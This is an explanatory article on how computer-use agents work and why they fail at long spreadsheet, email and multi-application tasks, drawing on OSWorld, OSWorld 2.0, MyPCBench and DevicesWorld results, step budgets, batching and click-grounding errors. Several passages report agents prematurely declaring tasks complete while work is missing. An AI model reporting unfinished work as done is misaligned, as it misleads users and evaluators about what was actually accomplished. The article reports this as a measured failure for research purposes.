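# Why computer-use agents fail on spreadsheet, email and multi-application tasks

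## How computer-use agents work and how they are tested

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer roughly as a person does. In a repeating loop, software shows the model the screen, the model chooses a mouse, keyboard or command-line action, and the software carries it out. Anthropic and OpenAI sell such agents, and there are free ones, such as the open-source OpenClaw. People mostly give them clerical work, such as moving totals into a spreadsheet, answering email, or filing an expense claim from receipts stored in three different places.

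As of late 2026, the best agents complete nearly nine in ten desktop tasks that take a person a few minutes, but fewer than half of those that take an hour or more, most of which involve several programs. To help explain this gap, this section describes what happens during a single run and what the tests count as success.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Put the total from Dana's invoice email into cell D14 of the budget sheet." The mail program is open, with the spreadsheet behind it. A program called the harness, which connects the model to the computer, sends the model this instruction and a screenshot. The model writes out some reasoning (the inbox is showing, Dana's message is third from the top) and ends with an action such as click(412, 236), which gives the screen position in pixels. The harness performs the click, waits for the screen to settle and takes a new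 screenshot, which shows the open message and a total of 4,180. The model switches windows, clicks cell D14, types the number, presses Enter and saves the file. It then ends the run by issuing DONE to report that the task is complete. It can instead issue FAIL to report that the task is impossible. If it does neither, the harness stops it when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of steps allowed, and the grader marks the state of the computer at that point.

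A step is one round of this loop, in which the agent observes, decides and acts. (Some researchers call it a turn.) A tool call is a single action, such as a click, a typed string or a command. In the simplest set-up, each step contains one tool call, but many harnesses allow batching, where the agent issues several tool calls in one step without looking at the screen between them. For example, the agent could click cell D14, type 4,180, press Enter and save in one batch. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, measured the effect of batching in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). With batching, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps. Without it, the same model averaged about 190 tool calls and about 190 steps. A figure like "300 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent could batch.

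Grounding means turning an intention such as "click cell D14" into the right screen coordinates. Models most commonly work from a screenshot, but they can also use the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen, with their positions, that was originally made for screen readers. In *OSWORLD*, the paper that introduced the best-known test of these agents, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that even a trimmed tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They also tried Set-of-Mark, which draws labelled boxes around the elements in the screenshot so that the model can name a box instead of giving coordinates.

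All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, so harnesses discard some of it. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave the model only its three most recent observations and actions. In *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept the full text of past actions but only the 20 latest screenshots. In the example, the agent has not copied Dana's total, 4,180, to a clipboard, so after the email window closes it has the number only in an old screenshot and in anything it wrote down. The complete record of a run's observations and actions is called its trajectory. Researchers keep trajectories even when the agent no longer has access to the early parts.

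Xie and colleagues formalize the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see everything. At time t the computer is in some state s_t, which covers every file, message and window, including windows hidden behind others. The agent receives an observation o_t, which is the screenshot, the accessibility tree or both, and picks an action a_t. The computer then moves to a new state, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), where T describes how the machine responds. At the end, a reward function scores the run between 0 and 1.

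It matters for office work that o_t is much smaller than s_t. If Dana sent a corrected invoice an hour later and it landed in another folder, the right number for D14 is 4,310, but nothing in the instruction or on the screen indicates this. Hidden state is information that a task depends on but that is in neither the instruction nor the current screen.

The root cause of a failed run is the earliest uncorrected action that made it fail, however many sensible actions follow. For example, the agent might click D15 instead of D14 and never notice. A premature stop occurs when the agent declares the task done while required work is missing or unchecked, as when it issues DONE after a save command while a dialog about file formats is still open.

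### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 369 tasks on the Ubuntu version of Linux. The team took them from forums, tutorials, how-to videos and similar sources, and adapted 84 from older benchmarks. The agent needs only one application for 268 of the tasks, including 47 in LibreOffice Calc, an open-source spreadsheet program, and 15 in the email program Thunderbird. The other 101 involve several applications. Many tasks begin in the middle of somebody's work, with files already open. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the correct response to these is FAIL.

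For each task, the team wrote a script that inspects the computer after the agent has stopped. In one task, the agent must update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of receipts, and the script compares specified cells in the resulting spreadsheet with a reference copy. In another, the user has drafted a reminder to people who haven't paid tuition, and the agent must add their addresses from the payment record. The script reads the accessibility tree of the message window and checks the "To" field for the right addresses. An agent that reaches the right end state gets full credit, even if it took an odd series of actions to get there, but one that does nearly everything right usually gets no credit.

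The tasks are small. Computer science students who had not used the software before took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly.

On 28 July 2025 the team released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. According to the project's *OSWorld* website, it fixes tasks that users had reported as faulty, and the team runs submitted agents itself under uniform settings before listing them as verified. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 369 tasks and others 361. The grading works as before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the benchmark and found that the team had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the release, so scores from different months may come from slightly different tests.

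### OSWorld 2.0 and MyPCBench

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 to test whether agents can work coherently through long tasks, because short tasks could not measure this. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times longer than in the original OSWorld. Nearly 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or web services.

One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the correct amount in messy receipts, trace the order through copies of Gmail and a bank's website, and get the employee's details from an older report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to ask. An AI model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

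To make tests repeatable, XLANG Lab built 31 websites, including an inbox, a bank and a team chat. Live sites change their layout and block automated visitors, and testers can't reset them to the same starting point for the next agent.

Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which are requirements graded separately. All-or-nothing grading would be too coarse for tasks this long, since an agent that forgot a last check would get the same zero as one that did nothing. The grader checks the final state, not the order of the agent's steps. Programs grade most checkpoints by checking files and records. An AI model answers yes-or-no questions about things a program can't easily judge, such as whether an email suits the occasion. These questions make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

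Checkpoint grading produces two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit earned for checkpoints met, whether or not the agent finished. The two can differ widely. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints with 97% probability, independently, it would finish only 44% of its tasks (0.97 to the 27th power). Real checkpoints aren't independent, because one wrong invoice can make the agent fail five at once, so this example only illustrates how strict binary completion is.

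MyPCBench, by Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, has 184 tasks, all set on one computer belonging to a fictional person, Michael Scott, the office manager from the television series *The Office*. The computer has 17 web applications, all logged in and modelled on products such as Gmail, Slack and DoorDash. Their records include 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 679 calendar events. The records agree with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two card charges, a calendar entry and some chat messages.

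The researchers based the tasks on requests from OpenClaw's users. A simple task is to send Pam a hundred dollars after checking that she is in the contacts. A harder one is to work out how much money Michael sends each month and to whom, then rank the recipients in a Calc spreadsheet. About 68% of the tasks involve more than one application. The instructions leave out many details that are somewhere in the data.

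Here, an AI judge grades each task against 3 to 13 written criteria (6.5 on average), checking each one against the agent's whole action history and screenshots rather than the final state alone. These criteria serve as checkpoints. Jang and colleagues use "perfect" for binary completion, and their rubric score is a partial score. An AI judge can make mistakes that a file comparison can't, but because it sees the trajectory, it can also assess an answer that the agent reported but never saved.

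### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In the 2024 paper, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-4 using the accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while the students completed 72.36%. Agents given only screenshots completed less than 6%.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists later scores. In December 2025, a system from the company Simular reached 72.6%, about the same as the students, by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. By 1 August 2026, a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 86.0%. The top entry, at 90.2%, was Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can also write and run code.

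Most of this rise surely reflects better computer use, and agents can now complete most short desktop tasks. But some of it may come from changes to the test, since the 2024 agents were allowed 15 steps and the 2026 agents 100, and the tasks were repaired in between. The agents' 90% against the students' 72% also doesn't prove that agents now beat people, because the students were new to the software and worked on the unrepaired tasks.

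MyPCBench looks harder. Jang and colleagues tested six models on it, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 55.4% of tasks and had a partial score of 81.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%. Both models are older than the current ones, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing kinds of task.

At launch, the best result on OSWorld 2.0 came from Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score with batching and a budget of 500 steps. Later results are hard to compare because the benchmark's two releases, from 24 June and 8 August 2026, have different tasks and grading, and some companies run only the subset that works without internet access. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official ranking had not changed between 25 June and early September, so the newer results come from other sources. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build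 the benchmark, lists the highest binary score on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent benchmarks, collects companies' own results and notes the conditions of each. The table compares the main results.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab's run, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's list, release not given |
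| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI's list, release not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, August release, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% | benchmark authors' run, August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google's run, August release, offline subset, best of three |

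The two Snorkel AI rows for Claude Opus 5 are both labelled "max" for reasoning effort and both used batching, yet they differ by 13 points in binary completion. Snorkel AI gives no reason, though different releases are one possible explanation. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does, so some tasks may have dropped out of that run, or the score may be an average over several runs. The 44.33% score is the best published result, but a range of 31% to 44% describes Claude Opus 5's performance more fairly.

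Models are easier to compare on the offline subset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports partial scores of 72.6% for that model, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists a result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Because a completed task earns full partial credit, the average credit on the tasks an agent did not complete can be calculated. It was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and is about 60% for the better Claude Opus 5 row. The newer model completes more tasks and also gets further into the ones it fails, doing a good part of the job in most of them.

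### Scores by application

It is hard to establish whether agents do worst on spreadsheet, email and multi-application tasks. Xie and colleagues published their 2024 results for five groups of applications, which combine spreadsheet and email tasks with tasks in other programs. The Office group covers the spreadsheet program Calc and LibreOffice's word processor and slide program. Daily covers the email program Thunderbird, the Chrome browser and the VLC media player. Professional covers the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP, and OS covers the system's own utilities.

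| Agent and input (2024) | OS | Office | Daily | Professional | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accessibility tree | 20.83% | 3.58% | 25.64% | 26.53% | 2.97% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot and tree | 16.66% | 6.99% | 24.50% | 18.37% | 4.64% |
| GPT-4V, Set-of-Mark | 8.33% | 8.55% | 22.84% | 14.28% | 6.57% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot only | 12.50% | 1.86% | 7.58% | 4.08% | 6.04% |
| People | 75.00% | 71.79% | 70.51% | 73.47% | 73.27% |

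The three strongest agents in the table scored low on office and multi-application tasks. No combination of model and input that Xie and colleagues tried passed more than 8.55% of office tasks or 7.56% of multi-application tasks, while the best agents passed about a quarter of the Daily group. People did about equally well on every group (bottom row), so something about the office and multi-application tasks was hard for agents in particular.

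The evidence on email is much weaker. Thunderbird accounts for only 15 of the 78 Daily tasks, so Daily's score, though one of the better ones, does not show how well agents handle email. Evidence that email is a weak spot would have to come from elsewhere, probably from tasks where email is one step in a longer task. The evidence on spreadsheets is better because Calc accounts for 47 of the 117 office tasks, though its score is also combined with those for documents and slides.

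These models are old, and the low scores of 2024 may no longer hold. The verified results that Yutori reproduces are overall scores, which aren't enough to determine how a model did on each type of task. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so it failed about 50 of 361 tasks. The benchmark has fewer than 50 Calc tasks, so in principle the model could have failed all of them. Even if all 50 failures were on tasks with several applications, the model would still have passed roughly half of those tasks, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

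More recently, on MyPCBench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of all tasks but 36% of those spanning seven or more applications. GPT-5.5 fell from 29.3% to 4.5%, and the three weakest models completed none of the tasks spanning seven or more applications. Judging by the percentages, that group could be as small as 22 tasks, in which case 4.5% would be a single success. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but all of these models did worse on that group than overall. The older gap in performance on multi-application tasks had not closed by 2026, at least for models of that generation.

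These tasks may have length in common. Epoch AI uses other researchers' count of the fewest clicks, key presses and text entries that each OSWorld task requires. The median task needs six actions. About 12% need more than 20, and 5% need more than 50. Calc tasks and tasks with several applications need more than the rest. One of the longest, which needs 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams against an answer key and enter detailed scores in an open spreadsheet.

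Epoch AI doubts that task length explains much of the difference between models on OSWorld, because very few of its tasks are long. Length could still explain much of the difference between kinds of task. A task that takes 40 actions gives an agent more chances to make a mistake than one that takes six. An agent also could not have finished the 40-action task under the 2024 limit of 15 steps, with one action per step.

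## What happens when the step budget runs out

Agents now get 500 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, far more than the 15 they had in 2024, but they can still run out. If an agent reaches the limit after filling in a long form correctly but before pressing "Submit", the form counts as not submitted.

### Why evaluators limit steps

Each step costs money because the model has to process the instruction, some screenshots and the history of the run again. At the prices XLANG Lab reports in *OSWORLD 2.0*, running Claude Opus 4.8 once through the 108 tasks costs about $7,800.

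Steps also take time, and they tend to get slower as a run goes on. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed an open-source agent called Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks with a budget of 50 steps. In every application, 75% to 94% of the time went to calls in which the model planned an action or reviewed the previous one. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because Agent S2 sent the model the whole history each time. The agent needed all 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. In another example, an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds.

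An agent stuck in a loop, such as repeatedly pressing a button that does nothing, may never issue DONE or FAIL, so without a limit its run would never end. Some evaluators also set a time limit. *CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents repair their own errors, allowed 150 steps and one hour for each MyPCBench task.

No step budget is inherently correct. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page lists results at 150, 300 and 500 steps. According to the page, the 500-step budget is meant to resemble realistic long work, while the 150-step budget shows differences in efficiency more clearly. Epoch AI reports only the results at 500 steps, the leaderboard's default.

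A trajectory that XLANG Lab published for the expense-claim task shows how much the choice of step budget can matter. The agent had read the account codes in the reimbursement policy by step 9 and was opening hotel receipts around step 100. It looked up the employee number in an old report at step 139, checked the card charges at step 249, started the new form at step 290 and submitted it at step 492, eight steps before the limit. If it had worked in the same way with a budget of 300, it would have run out of steps soon after starting the form, and with a budget of 150, before checking the card charges.

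The claim earned a partial score of 0.76. It had the wrong location for a daily allowance, and its attachments were missing a few images. The agent had already submitted it, so a budget of 1,000 steps would not have changed the score.

### How many steps agents waste

An agent that takes unnecessary steps reaches any step limit sooner. To measure these extra steps, Abhyankar and colleagues needed to know how many steps each task requires. Two computer science graduate students worked out the shortest path they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, checked each other's work, and carried out every path by hand to confirm that the grader accepted the result. They used keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, since a typical user would not write one.

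Each path has two step counts. The first counts every action as a step, while the second
counts all the actions an agent could take from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column, as one step. For the spreadsheet program Calc, grouping cuts the average path from 13.6 steps to 5.9, the largest reduction for any application. For the email program Thunderbird, the average falls only from 9.6 to 8.8, presumably because email work keeps opening new windows, and the agent has to look at each before it can continue.

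Abhyankar and colleagues then scored the published trajectories of 16 agents. A failed task earns nothing. A completed task earns the number of steps needed divided by the number of steps taken, so an agent that takes 20 steps over a 10-step task gets half a point. In symbols, the score is the average over all tasks of

r × (t_exp / t_actual),

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, t_exp is the length of the students' path and t_actual is the length of the agent's.

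Abhyankar and colleagues summarize the result as a fall from 42.5% to 17.4% for the best agent, but in their detailed results these numbers belong to two different agents. UI-TARS-1.5, a model from ByteDance, had the highest ordinary success rate, 42.5%. Its rate falls to 23.7% when every action counts as a step and to 14.3% when the students' paths are grouped. Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 had a slightly lower ordinary success rate, 41.4%, but was more efficient, scoring 28.2% and 17.4% on the same two measures.

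Overall, the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. These figures describe completed tasks, since failures score zero however short they are. OSWorld's own grader gave these runs full credit despite the extra steps, which cause failure only when the budget is tight. At 2.7 times the necessary length, an average Calc task would take about 37 steps, which fits within a 50-step budget but is more than twice the 2024 budget.

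How the agent observes the screen can also affect whether it reaches the limit. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 on one Calc task in three ways. It took 14 steps with screenshots alone, all 50 when they added the accessibility tree, and 10 when they also drew labelled boxes around the elements. A task in LibreOffice's word processor took 21, 50 and 16 steps in the same three set-ups. These are single tasks, and the tree saved steps in some other applications, so they show only that the same model can stay well within a budget or use all of it, depending on its set-up.

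Their data also give a rough maximum for the share of failures in 2025 that could have come from running out of steps. They calculated a separate penalty for failures, based on the share of the budget that each failed run used. Dividing this penalty by the failure rate gives the average share, which was about 38% for UI-TARS-1.5 and 44% for Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5. A run that reaches the limit uses 100% of its budget, so at most about 38% and 44% of these agents' failures could have come from running out. For Agent S2 with Claude 3.7, the maximum is about 64%.

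Running out of steps is mostly no longer a problem on short tasks. Yutori lists a limit of 100 steps per task for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, so an agent could take sixteen times as many steps as the median task needs and still finish.

### OSWorld 2.0 at 150, 300 and 500 steps

The results differ for long tasks. The table shows Snorkel AI's results for agents it lists at all three budgets, with binary completion first and the partial score second. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

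| Model | Batching | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 13% / 46.7% | 13% / 49.5% | 13% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | no | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | no | 1.9% / 7.1% | 4.6% / 14.4% | 4.6% / 22.1% |

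Claude Opus 4.7 completed 5 of 108 tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 14 with 300 and 15 with 500. Most of the tasks it could complete therefore counted as failures at the 150-step limit only because it needed more steps. Its runs averaged 318 steps when the limit was 500, so at least 48% of them must have gone past step 150.

The next 200 steps increased completion much less. The partial score rose by another 9.3 points, so the agent was still doing useful work, but only one more task met every checkpoint. A difference of one task could be chance, because agents don't behave identically from run to run.

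Snorkel AI estimates that Opus 4.7 costs about $10 per task at 150 steps, $23 at 300 and $36 at 500. Each increase added about $1,400 over the whole benchmark, but the model completed nine more tasks after the first and only one more after the second.

GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks at every budget. Its runs averaged only 95 steps with a 500-step budget, partly because it does much of its work with code, which takes fewer steps than clicking. A few runs did use the extra steps, since raising the budget from 150 to 300 increased its cost per task from about $17 to $25.50 and its partial score by 2.8 points. Raising the budget beyond 300 changed neither. GPT-5.5 looks nearly three times as good as Opus 4.7 in the 150-step results, but about equal to it in the 500-step results.

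A newer agent benefits from more steps even though it uses batching. Yutori, which makes an agent called Navigator n2, reports partial scores for it of 45.5%, 62.0% and 65.2% at the three budgets. As with Opus 4.7, most of the gain came before step 300. Yutori does not list binary completion for these runs, so it is unclear how many of them finished the task.

### A step is not a fixed amount of work

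GPT-5.5 always batches tool calls, while the Claude models do so only when the tester turns batching on. In the table above, Opus 4.7 was limited to one tool call per step and GPT-5.5 could make several, so they did not really have the same budget. The next table, from XLANG Lab's 500-step runs, shows how much difference batching makes. All figures except completion are averages per task.

| Model | Batching | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost | Binary completion |
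|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 103 | 481.8 | 224,000 | $72.40 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 190.5 | 190.5 | 259,500 | $76.10 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 160.7 | 597.1 | 150,000 | $33.60 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 318.4 | 318.4 | 150,500 | $35.80 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 95.2 | 149.8 | 37,100 | $25.50 | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 253.3 | 253.3 | 185,900 | $22.30 | 8.3% |
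| MiniMax M3 | no | 326.7 | 326.7 | 70,800 | $2.40 | 4.6% |

With batching, Opus 4.8 made nearly five tool calls per step, and Opus 4.7 made nearly four. If XLANG Lab had capped each run at 500 tool calls instead of capping steps, it would have cut off many of the batched Opus 4.7 runs, which averaged well over 500 calls. The change would have barely affected GPT-5.5.

Batching raised the completion rate of Opus 4.7 from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. This may be because fewer batched runs reached the step limit with only the last few checkpoints unfinished. But the batched agent also took nearly twice as many actions per task, so it may have done more checking or worked differently, and the gain is only about five tasks. Batching can also cause errors. If an unexpected dialog opens after the first click, the remaining actions in the batch are applied to the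 dialog.

Batching halved the number of steps for Opus 4.7 but cut the cost by only 6%, and the number of output tokens hardly changed. The choice of model affects cost much more. Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each task it completed, against about $185 for batched Opus 4.7 and $195 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8, the strongest model, completed 20.6% of tasks compared with GPT-5.5's 13%, but used six times as many output tokens.

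Steps are also a poor measure of time. *DEVICESWORLD* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that involve several devices and recorded how long they took. Qwen3.7-Plus took 33.5 steps and 4.5 minutes per task, or about 8 seconds per step. Claude Opus 4.8 took only 26 steps but needed 12 minutes, or about 28 seconds per step. At that speed, an agent would reach Hu and colleagues' time limit at about step 130, before it reached their step limit. These timings depend on server speed as well as the model.

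Minutes matter more than steps to someone waiting for the work. OpenAI used simulations to estimate how long its models take on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. By these estimates, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, and Astra also has the higher partial score. Opus 4.7, by contrast, could only gain points in the budget comparison by working longer.

### How often agents run out

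XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label reports on four models' trajectories to find out what went wrong in the 500-step runs, and people then checked the labels. One label, "step/time exhaustion", means the limit substantially held the agent back and kept it from finishing, usually after long exploration, repeated attempts or slow clicking. A run can have several labels.

| Model | Runs that ran out | Runs with repeated, fruitless attempts |
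|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.1% | 90.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.5% | 95.4% |

Running out of steps is a real problem for some models, but it affected only one GPT-5.5 run and accounts for less than a third of the runs even for MiniMax M3. Agents far more often stopped on their own with the work unfinished. The labellers found such premature stops in at least 75% of each model's runs.

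The right-hand column counts runs in which an agent looped through retries, resets or redundant checks without learning enough to move on. Nearly all of Opus 4.7's runs include such loops, but only about a quarter ran out of steps. In most loops, the agent eventually tries something else or gives up on that part of the task, and the loop has only used up steps that the agent might need later.

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which fits the idea that retries use up the budget. With only four models, the match could be a coincidence. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own runs and its competitors', and human checking may not have removed every resulting bias.

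XLANG Lab also counted the agents' actions by type. Clicks made up 27.4%, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0%, and waits, in which the agent does nothing and then looks at the screen again, 13.9%. Some waiting is necessary, such as while a page loads, but about one action in seven is a lot when each wait may use up a full step. In a separate breakdown by activity, agents spent more steps working out what was on the screen, how a tool worked or what a document contained than carrying out the task.

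### What agents were doing when they ran out

The exhaustion label doesn't show where an agent got stuck. Li and colleagues studied this in DevicesWorld, a benchmark of 6,140 tasks across Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. In a typical task, the agent reads a verification code on one phone, finds a contact on another, and fills in a form in a desktop browser. They tested five agents on a fixed selection of tasks with a budget of 50 steps, and the best completed 12.5%.

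Of the failed runs, 41.7% ended because the agent ran out of steps or time. In the rest, the agent wrongly declared the task complete. Running out accounted for 61.9% of Qwen3.7-Plus's failures but only 25.0% of GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5 was again the least likely to run out. These rates are higher than on OSWorld 2.0, which is unsurprising because the agents had a tenth of the steps.

Li and colleagues then sorted the exhausted runs by the earliest major problem that led to the failure:

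| What the agent could not do | Share of exhausted runs |
|---|---|
| Find the information it needed | 44.6% |
| Complete the operation on the target device | 34.9% |
| Recover after an explicit error message | 20.5% |

In the largest group, the agent often opened the right application but failed to reach the right page. It switched back and forth between calendar views or repeated a search that had already returned no results. In one task about a calendar conflict, an agent read the relevant policy and the original spreadsheet on the desktop but could not get the correct time from the phone's calendar. It needed that time to update the spreadsheet, so it never started the update, though it may well have been able to do it. For Claude Opus 4.8, missing information accounted for 60.0% of the runs that used up the step budget.

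In the second group, the agent knew what to enter but could not enter it. It might know the full text of a note but get stuck in the dialog for creating the file, or fill in a web form but fail to confirm it. Time pickers, save buttons and the position of the text cursor caused much of the trouble. Desktop office software has these too, so the same kind of failure is likely there, although the percentages may differ from those on phones.

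The third group had the clearest warnings. The computer reported an invalid command, a wrong device or an element that no longer existed, but the agent changed its last action only slightly and got the same error again. Some of these runs involved repeated timeouts on the Android phones, which may have come from the test software rather than the model.

Agents may repeat themselves partly because of limited memory. Four of the five agents received the text of only the ten most recent steps, so by step 30 they had no record of a search that failed at step 15. Li and colleagues did not test whether a longer history would help. They instead recommend that an agent keep a list of what it has found and what is still missing, and change its approach after several steps without anything new. It could also move on to parts of the task that don't depend on the blocked one, so that a single dialog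 it can't get past would not use up the whole step budget.

### Whether a larger budget helps

Li and colleagues conclude that running out of steps does not mean a task needed more, since the agents were repeating themselves rather than advancing. That is probably right for many of their runs, but they tested only one budget, so they could not see what would have happened at step 60 or 100. The conclusion also doesn't hold in general. On OSWorld 2.0, doubling Opus 4.7's budget from 150 to 300 steps nearly tripled the number of tasks it completed. Its runs on the additional tasks had been slow and needed only more steps.

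The benefit of more steps shrinks quickly once an agent has enough to work as it normally does. At 500 steps, 26 of Opus 4.7's runs still ran out. If a much larger budget had allowed all 26 to succeed, the model would have completed 41 of 108 tasks (38%) and failed the other 62% for different reasons. The true gain would almost certainly be smaller, because between 300 and 500 steps the model mostly met more checkpoints in tasks it still failed.

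Extra steps are also of limited use after a mistake. Hu and colleagues restarted agents at or soon after the decisive error in the agents' own failed runs and gave them up to 100 more steps. Even with three attempts, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any starting point.

A step limit should do the most damage on the longest tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, none of the four models in XLANG Lab's comparison completed any of the 17 tasks that take a person 163 minutes or more. The 500-step limit could be part of the explanation for Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3, but GPT-5.5 ran out of steps only once in the whole benchmark.

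## Reading crowded screens and clicking the right place

In XLANG Lab's breakdown of runs on OSWorld 2.0, agents spent 15.5% of their steps locating things on the screen, more than on any other activity.

An agent misreads the screen when it gets the content wrong, such as reading 4,180 as 4,130 or taking a subtotal for the total. It misclicks when the coordinates it gives fall outside the target it has chosen. Either mistake can put a number in the wrong cell, so the result alone doesn't show which one happened. The two need different fixes because more accurate clicking doesn't help an agent that has picked the wrong row.

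### From screenshot to click

Suppose again that an agent has to type the total from Dana's invoice into cell D14. The harness first takes a screenshot, perhaps 1920 by 1080 pixels. The screenshot shows a single moment, so a menu may still be opening or a tooltip may cover the cell. In XLANG Lab's runs, the harness paused for three seconds after every action, which gives most windows time to finish updating.

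The harness may then shrink the picture to a size that suits the model. Jang and colleagues captured the MyPCBench desktop at 1280 by 800 pixels. Their Claude agent shrank each image to 1280 by 720, their Qwen agent fitted images to a token budget, and their OpenAI agent passed them on unchanged. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels and blurs thin strokes, so a 3 can look like an 8.

Next, the model divides the picture into small square patches, converts each into a list of numbers, and then works with these lists instead of the pixels. In some open models, a patch is 28 pixels on each side, enough to cover two or three spreadsheet rows, so a single list has to capture which text belongs to which row.

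The model recognizes text and elements from the patches. To locate cell D14, it has to find the 14 at the left edge and the D at the top, then work out where that row and column meet in a grid of nearly identical cells. It can misread a digit, lose the row halfway across, or overlook that a different cell is selected. It can also read every character correctly and still take the wrong number. In XLANG Lab's expense-claim task, one receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs on the claim, but all four amounts appear on the same crowded page.

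The model then writes its action as text. Some models give pixel positions and others give fractions of the screen, such as doubleClick(0.254, 0.104) for a point 25.4% of the way across and 10.4% of the way down. The numbers can be slightly off, or the text can be malformed. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an error in which the agent chooses the right action but leaves out a character, such as a quotation mark, so the harness can't interpret it.

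Finally, the harness converts the coordinates to the real screen and clicks. If it shrank the screenshot from 1920 by 1080 to 1280 by 720, it multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, so click(400, 300) becomes a click at (600, 450). In the MyPCBench set-up for Claude, only the vertical coordinate needs converting, by a factor of 800/720. If a harness skipped that conversion, a click that belonged at a vertical coordinate of 667 would land at 600, about four spreadsheet rows too high, and the model would appear to have aimed badly. Even a correctly converted click can hit the wrong thing if the screen has changed since the screenshot.

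### A six-pixel error in a spreadsheet

A default row in LibreOffice Calc is 0.45 cm high, which is 17 pixels at 100% zoom on a display set to the usual 96 pixels per inch (0.45 ÷ 2.54 × 96). Shrinking the screenshot from 1920 by 1080 to 1280 by 720 reduces the row to 11.3 pixels, so its edge is 5.7 pixels from its centre. If the model's click is 6 pixels below the middle of D14 in the shrunken screenshot, the harness scales the error to 9 pixels on the real screen and selects D15 instead. In a full-size screenshot, the same 6-pixel error would have stayed inside D14.

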